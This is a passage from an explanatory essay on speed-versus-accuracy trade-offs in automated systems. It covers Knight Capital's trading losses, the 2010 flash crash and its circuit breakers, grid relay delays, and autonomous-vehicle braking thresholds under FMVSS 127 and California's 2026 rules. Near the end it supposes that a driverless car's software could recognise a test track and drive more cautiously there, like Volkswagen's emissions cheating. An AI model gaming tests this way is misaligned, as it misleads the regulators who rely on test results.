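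An automatic limit could have stopped the losses much sooner. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average growth rate of about $2.5 million a second, the position would have passed the limit in under a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen showed no limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.

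Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Ten months before the failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could also send orders by mistake.

### The crash of 6 May 2010 and the five-second pause

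Knight's losses came from one firm's error, whereas in the crash of 6 May 2010, many programs that mostly worked as intended drove prices down together. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint staff report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 pm, on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume without bringing in buyers who would hold the contracts, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

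Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200 contracts. The E-mini's price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed to do this when automatic orders waiting to sell at lower prices were about to trigger one another. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise. Buyers had returned, although the fund's program was still selling.

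The pause probably helped. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider a trade but long enough for programs to cancel orders and submit new ones. But this is a single event with no comparison, and the price might have been about to recover anyway. The role of the fund's order is also disputed. The exchange pointed out that the order made up less than 9% of trading while it was active. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders in E-minis, including on that day.

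The pause did not cover individual shares, which traded at their worst prices after it. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check for bad data. Each firm's decision was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers. Sell orders were then filled at placeholder bids as low as one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

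A pause by the exchange stops buyers and sellers together, while pauses by separate firms can leave sellers with nobody to trade with.

### What each remedy can and can't do

Time delays work best against brief errors, so they did little in Ohio, where the overload persisted. Identical delays can also synchronise the failures they are meant to prevent, because devices that detect a problem at the same time will act at the same time. In Albustami and Taha's main simulation, 14 plants with one-second delays tripped within 1.7 seconds of the first. Different delays at different plants would spread the trips out and let each one change the conditions before the next relay acts. However, a plant with a longer delay takes on more of the risk of equipment damage for the benefit of everyone else, so its owner has a reason to set the relay faster than the grid needs.

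**Limits on total exposure** don't depend on recognising the error. Knight's $2 million limit could have blocked orders even if nobody knew about Power Peg, provided the software enforced it before sending each order. But a limit set too low stops legitimate trades, possibly including those a firm needs to reduce its risk on a bad day. If each firm has its own limit, the total can still be too large. The fund's $4.1 billion sale in 2010 was deliberate, so the fund's own limit might have allowed it.

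The equivalent in a power grid is a limit on how much generation one disturbance can remove. Planning for the loss of one component does not protect a grid when nine plants react to the same voltage. Planning for average demand failed in a similar way when a power cut stopped San Francisco's robotaxis at the same time. Spain could keep its grid further from the trip thresholds by holding the voltage below 420 kV, as the expert panel recommends. That would require more equipment to absorb reactive power, and consumers would probably pay for it. The equipment looks like a better investment than longer relay delays because the starting margin strongly affected the simulated cascade.

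Automatic pauses suit markets because stopping trading is fairly safe. Investors can't trade for a while, but little else goes wrong. A power grid can't be paused this way because supply has to match demand at every moment. The closest equivalent is disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest.

After the 2010 crash, US regulators introduced a rule that paused trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far in five minutes. Such pauses can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015, a newer version of the rule caused 1,278 halts in 471 securities, which made it hard to price funds that held many of the halted shares.

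A more basic objection is that traders who expect a halt will hurry to sell before it starts, which could bring the halt about. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the evidence for it is mixed:

| Market | Rule | What happened near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, studied by Cho, Russell and colleagues in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003) | Prices can't move past a daily limit | Prices sped up towards the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one |
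| Spain, studied by Abad and Pascual in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007) | Reaching a limit starts a short auction | No magnet effect |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 15-minute halt after a 5% fall, then closure for the day at 7% | The market fell from 5% to 7% within about two minutes of reopening |
| United States, March 2020 | 15-minute halt after a 7% fall, another at 13% | Four halts, but the market never reached 13% on those days |

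China suspended its trading-halt rule after four trading days. This fits the magnet effect well, because the second limit was close and would lock investors in until the next day. But the market was already falling, so some of the rush would have happened without any rule. In the United States, an industry group concluded that the 2020 halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though its members included the exchanges that run them. An approaching halt seems able to speed up selling, mainly when it would trap people for a long time. Traders have less reason to rush when pauses are short, the reopening is clear, and the limits are widely spaced.

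**Staged deployment** limits how many devices can have the same new error. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this did not help because all eight servers began receiving the retail programme's orders when it started on the morning of 1 August. Knight would have been better protected if it had sent a few orders through one server and compared the orders going in with those coming out before adding the next server.

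During a staged rollout, old and new versions run side by side and may handle the same instruction differently, as Knight's servers did. Staging also delays urgent corrections. If thousands of solar plants have relays that trip too early, changing them region by region leaves the remaining plants exposed for longer, but changing them all at once could introduce the same new mistake at every plant. A short first stage at a few dozen plants of different makes would catch many of those mistakes with little delay, provided the plants record the voltage at the relay.

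## Testing and regulating the choice

Uber's one-second wait and MCAS's reliance on a single sensor were engineering decisions that outsiders learned about only after people had died. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, argue that such engineering choices are hidden policy decisions. A car may injure its passenger if it brakes abruptly or hit a pedestrian if it waits, so whoever sets the waiting time decides how much risk each person bears. If only the manufacturer's engineers know the setting, they have made that decision without public debate or government oversight.

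US regulators see less evidence before a new car goes on sale than before a new drug does. The Food and Drug Administration can demand clinical data on a drug beforehand. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for cars, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency's strongest power is to order a recall afterwards. Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that show regulators how a particular car trades speed against accuracy. Regulators could then set standards in advance and judge after a crash whether the car's trade-off was reasonable.

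Such tools could also stop a manufacturer from blaming an ordinary bug on an unavoidable trade-off. Cooper and Levy's main example shows how easily the two are confused. They attribute the Uber crash largely to sensors that disagreed about the pedestrian for over six seconds, but the NTSB found that the software kept discarding her earlier positions, which a faster computer would not have fixed. An investigator can check for such a bug by replaying the sensor data with unlimited computing time. If the software still predicts the wrong path, slow computing was not the cause.

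Cooper and Levy also use "accuracy" mainly to mean agreement between a car's sensors and computers. A tool that measured only agreement would show nothing wrong when low sun blinds every camera at once, so regulators also need to know how often the sensors and computers agree on a wrong answer.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer, whether at a regulator or on the company's own safety team, can ask for a lot without waiting for new tools:

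| Ask for | Reason |
|---|---|
| False and missed actions together, for the same software at the latency it achieves in use | A company can improve either figure by letting the other get worse |
| The slowest responses from sensor to brakes, and how many responses the company measured | An average hides late actions |
| Results under overload, such as a crowded junction or hundreds of cars asking for help at once | Delays grow when many things go wrong together |
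| A test in which no human answers | The system may depend on a reply that never comes |
| A record of who chose each threshold, when and why | Someone has to know when the reasons no longer apply |

The first request guards against a common and possibly unintentional form of misleading reporting. A company might report the detection rate of a large neural network that takes 400 milliseconds alongside the response time of a small one that takes 50. Both figures would be true, but no car would achieve them together. The simplest protection is to count every late action as a missed one. Suppose a detector eventually recognises 995 of 1,000 pedestrians, 25 of them after the deadline. Counting those 25 as missed raises its miss rate from 0.5% to 3%.

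Designers should record the costs and response times they assumed when setting each threshold, and the conditions that would require a new decision. Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights, a precaution that dated from when the fleet was smaller. A note to review the precaution when the fleet doubled might have prompted someone to work out what would happen in a blackout.

### How many hours without an error are enough

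Suppose a car has driven 5,000 hours without a single false action. If false actions happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

r = 3/n

For 5,000 hours, the bound is one false action in about 1,700 hours. The car may be much better than that, but the test hasn't shown it. Stricter claims need far more driving:

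| To show a rate below | Hours needed with no false action | Time for 100 cars driving 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | About 8,200 years |

The last row gives the usual limit for catastrophic failures in transport, and nobody can show by driving that a vehicle meets it. Flight testing could demonstrate most of the limits that LeClair and colleagues proposed for light aircraft, but the strictest would still take 300,000 flight hours.

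A good system can easily fail a test like this. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000 hours, twice as good as the first row requires, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a false action. One false action raises the hours needed from 30,000 to about 47,000, but it doesn't prove that the system is too risky. The company should decide before the test how it will handle a false action, because otherwise it can keep driving until the figures happen to look good.

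For missed actions, n is the number of real emergencies, not the number of hours. Showing that a car misses fewer than 1% of emergencies takes about 300 emergencies without a miss. If an emergency occurs once every 1,000 hours, that would take 300,000 hours of driving, so testers have to stage most of them.

The calculation also holds only if the software and the conditions stay the same. A software update can make the earlier hours irrelevant, and 30,000 hours on dry motorways are weak evidence of how the system will perform on a city street in the rain.

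### Simulation, replay and running without control

Developers can collect test hours faster by running the software in shadow mode, in which it makes decisions but cannot act on them. A person drives while the software records when it would have braked. If 10,000 customers each drive for an hour a day, the software accumulates 30,000 hours in three days. Whenever the software would have braked hard but the driver carried on safely, braking would probably have been a false action, though the driver may just have been lucky.

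Shadow mode is less useful for finding missed and late actions. Careful drivers slow down early, so the software is tested in few emergencies. And once the software's choice differs from the driver's, the recording no longer shows what would have happened if the software had been driving. For example, if the software would have braked two seconds earlier, nobody can tell whether the car would have been hit from behind.

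Replaying past crashes and near misses has the same limitation, because the other road users in a recording can't react. It is still a good way to check that a new version no longer makes an old mistake. To catch actions that come too late, testers have to run the replay on the same type of computer the vehicle uses and feed in the data at its original pace. They also need complete recordings. Cooper and Levy note that these are hard to get because recording can slow the software down.

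Simulation can produce dangers too rare or too risky to stage. A tester can repeat the same event with different delays to find the point at which collisions begin, or overload the computer without endangering anyone. But a million simulated hours bound the error rate only in the simulator, which may leave out real delays. Dehler and colleagues' simulation, for example, omitted the delay from sensors and object detection.

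These methods work best together. Simulation can find likely failures, a test track can check the timing of the real brakes, and shadow mode can count false actions. A small first deployment is still needed, because other people may respond to the system in ways nobody predicted.

### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, or FMVSS 127, tests for both missed and false braking. It covers cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). The legal text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out these tests:

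| Situation | Speed of the car under test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Car ahead travelling at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Car 12–40 metres ahead starts to brake | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | No contact |
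| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | No contact |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of unneeded braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of unneeded braking |

Some of the pedestrian tests also take place in the dark. The standard doesn't limit latency or set a detection threshold, but a car that responds too slowly will hit the dummy. In the test with the hidden child, the dummy walks at 5 km/h and comes into view roughly 1.7 seconds before a car doing 50 km/h would hit it. Braking at 7 m/s² accounts for 1.0 of those seconds, which leaves a time budget of about 0.7 seconds. The car in the earlier time-budget table needed 0.6 seconds for everything except waiting for more evidence, so it would just pass, without time for even one extra reading.

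The tests for false braking are much weaker. Manufacturers know both scenes in advance, and each run covers only the last five seconds before the car reaches the plate or the gap, so a thousand clean runs would cover less than an hour and a half of driving. Testers also have to avoid rain, fog, low sun and overhead objects such as bridges and road signs. Truck drivers have complained about false braking caused by overpass shadows and by guardrails on bends, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. This standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, but a car with the same fault could pass it.

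FMVSS 127 gives manufacturers a strong reason to make cars brake on less evidence, but it includes only a weak check on needless braking. A better check would also measure how often cars already on the road brake needlessly.

As of early December 2026, most manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking rule, FMVSS 127, from 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years. The delay is not final, although the title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests otherwise and Land Line reported it as final. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. An industry group's court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead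 for FMVSS 127*.

NHTSA's reason is that preliminary tests found 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024 the agency estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. Nearly all new cars already have automatic emergency braking under a voluntary agreement, but that agreement demands little. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system can qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, although many current systems do far better.

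*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the two-year delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. The delay would be easier to justify if the agency used it to develop a better test.

Another proposed change could make a car that reacts slowly appear to stop quickly. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed measuring the stopping distance of driverless cars without pedals from the moment the software sends the braking command, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That is a fair way to test brakes, but it leaves out the time for sensing and deciding. In the time-budget table, the steps before the brakes respond take 450 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres.

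### California's 2026 rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV summarises them in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and a background paper for legislators, California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), gives more detail. They list time limits for only the first three of these delays:

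| Delay | Limit |
|---|---|
| Answering a phone call from emergency officials | 30 seconds |
| Answering an official who uses the car's own voice link | 30 seconds |
| Directing cars to leave an emergency zone | 2 minutes after the company receives the order |
| The cars' journey out of the zone | None |
| Moving a stopped car after someone has answered the call | None |
| Answering a car's own request for help | None |
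| Sending messages between a car and its remote assistant | None |
| The driving software's response, including deliberate waits | None |

The rule requiring companies to answer the phone within 30 seconds took effect on 1 July. It addresses the 53 minutes that a dispatcher spent on one call during the San Francisco blackout, but a company can answer immediately and still take half an hour to move the car. Companies also need enough staff to meet the 30-second limit when calls surge in a blackout, so the DMV should test the line with many simultaneous calls.

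Cannon (2026) reports in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that cars must be out of an emergency zone within two minutes. The DMV instead describes a duty to direct them to leave, which is much easier to meet. A car 500 metres inside the zone, in traffic moving at 5 km/h, needs six minutes to get out.

Companies no longer have to report disengagements, when a test driver took over or the automation shut down for safety. They must instead report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to drive it away or retrieve it. They must include how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. These reports should make the next mass stoppage much easier to see, although companies don't have to report a car that waits a long time and then drives on by itself.

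The rules also require reports of hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 m/s with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second. Each report must name the type of object that seemed to trigger the braking, which could help the DMV identify false actions. But the requirement covers only vehicles with testing permits, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so a commercial robotaxi service on slower city streets doesn't have to report its hard braking.

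That is a serious gap, because needless braking is a plausible cause of many crashes. The Assembly's paper cites a study in which 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The figure doesn't show how many of the cars had braked needlessly, so the braking reports would be useful.

A company also has to complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before its light vehicles can move on to the next. At an average of 25 mph, that is 2,000 hours. Even if the vehicles take no false actions in that time, the testing shows only that their false-action rate is below about 1 in 670 hours. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles per phase, or 10,000 hours at 50 mph, so testing with no false actions would show a rate below about 1 in 3,300 hours. These minimums can keep out obviously unready vehicles, but meeting them can't show that a vehicle is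 safe.

The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe. This is the best place for the evidence in the reviewer's checklist. In particular, the DMV could ask manufacturers to report the delays that its rules don't limit.

### Secrecy

Cooper and Levy's proposal depends on companies disclosing information that many prefer to keep private. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often remote staff help their vehicles. Senator Markey's office (2026) takes the differences in their latency as a sign that each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous.

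Without the assistance rate, outsiders can't work out whether a company has enough staff for a normal day, let alone a blackout.

Companies have some reason not to tell competitors how often their cars ask for help, since the rate gives some indication of how mature their software is. The public could also misread the rate, because a company can lower it either by improving its software or by making its cars ask for help only when they are very unsure. If regulators rewarded a low rate by itself, they would encourage companies to let their cars guess. The rate is useful only alongside data on the mistakes that cars make without help and the mistakes that assistants make.

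These are good reasons to be careful about publishing the figures, but not to keep them from regulators, who can receive them in confidence. Confidential reports would only partly satisfy Cooper and Levy, who also want the public to have a say in the choice. A regulator could publish broad results, such as the share of requests that waited more than a minute, without revealing how the software works.

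The US government has recently moved away from this. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles. Because it was voluntary, the programme might have revealed little about the most secretive companies, but its withdrawal leaves more of the oversight to states such as California.

### Why one threshold can't fit every road

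Even a regulator with all the data would struggle to choose one threshold. Cooper and Levy describe the trade-off between speed and correctness as a movable dial. A car that detects a possible pedestrian far ahead on an empty country road may have time to check, but on a busy city street an extra half-second of checking could be fatal.

The harm from a false action also changes. In the earlier C/D example, emergency braking was worthwhile above a 5% chance of a collision, because the car behind might crash. If no car is behind and needless braking does 2 units of harm instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.2%. If a regulator required a 5% threshold everywhere, the car would ignore a 1% chance of hitting someone even with no car behind it. With a 0.2% threshold everywhere, it could brake hard in front of another car when the chance of a collision ahead was only 1 in 500.

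Regulators can avoid this problem by setting limits on results instead, as FMVSS 127 does. The manufacturer then chooses the thresholds but has to explain how they change with speed, weather and traffic. This works only if the limits cover both kinds of error, because a no-contact test alone favours a car that brakes for everything.

A movable threshold also makes cheating easier. Cooper and Levy recall that Volkswagen used software to misrepresent its diesel cars' emissions. A car that legitimately adapts to its surroundings could also recognise a test track and drive more cautiously there, and it would be hard to prove from the code that this was cheating. Regulators should therefore vary the tests without notice and compare the results with records from ordinary driving.

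Checking separate limits for different conditions takes much more evidence. If 2% of a fleet's driving takes place on rainy nights, showing a false-action rate below 1 in 10,000 hours for those nights alone takes 1.5 million hours of ordinary driving. A regulator can't ask for that in every combination of weather, light and traffic. It could require direct evidence for the few conditions where errors would do the most harm, and restrict driving in the others until the fleet has more experience. California's new rules already let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operating weather without suspending its whole permit.
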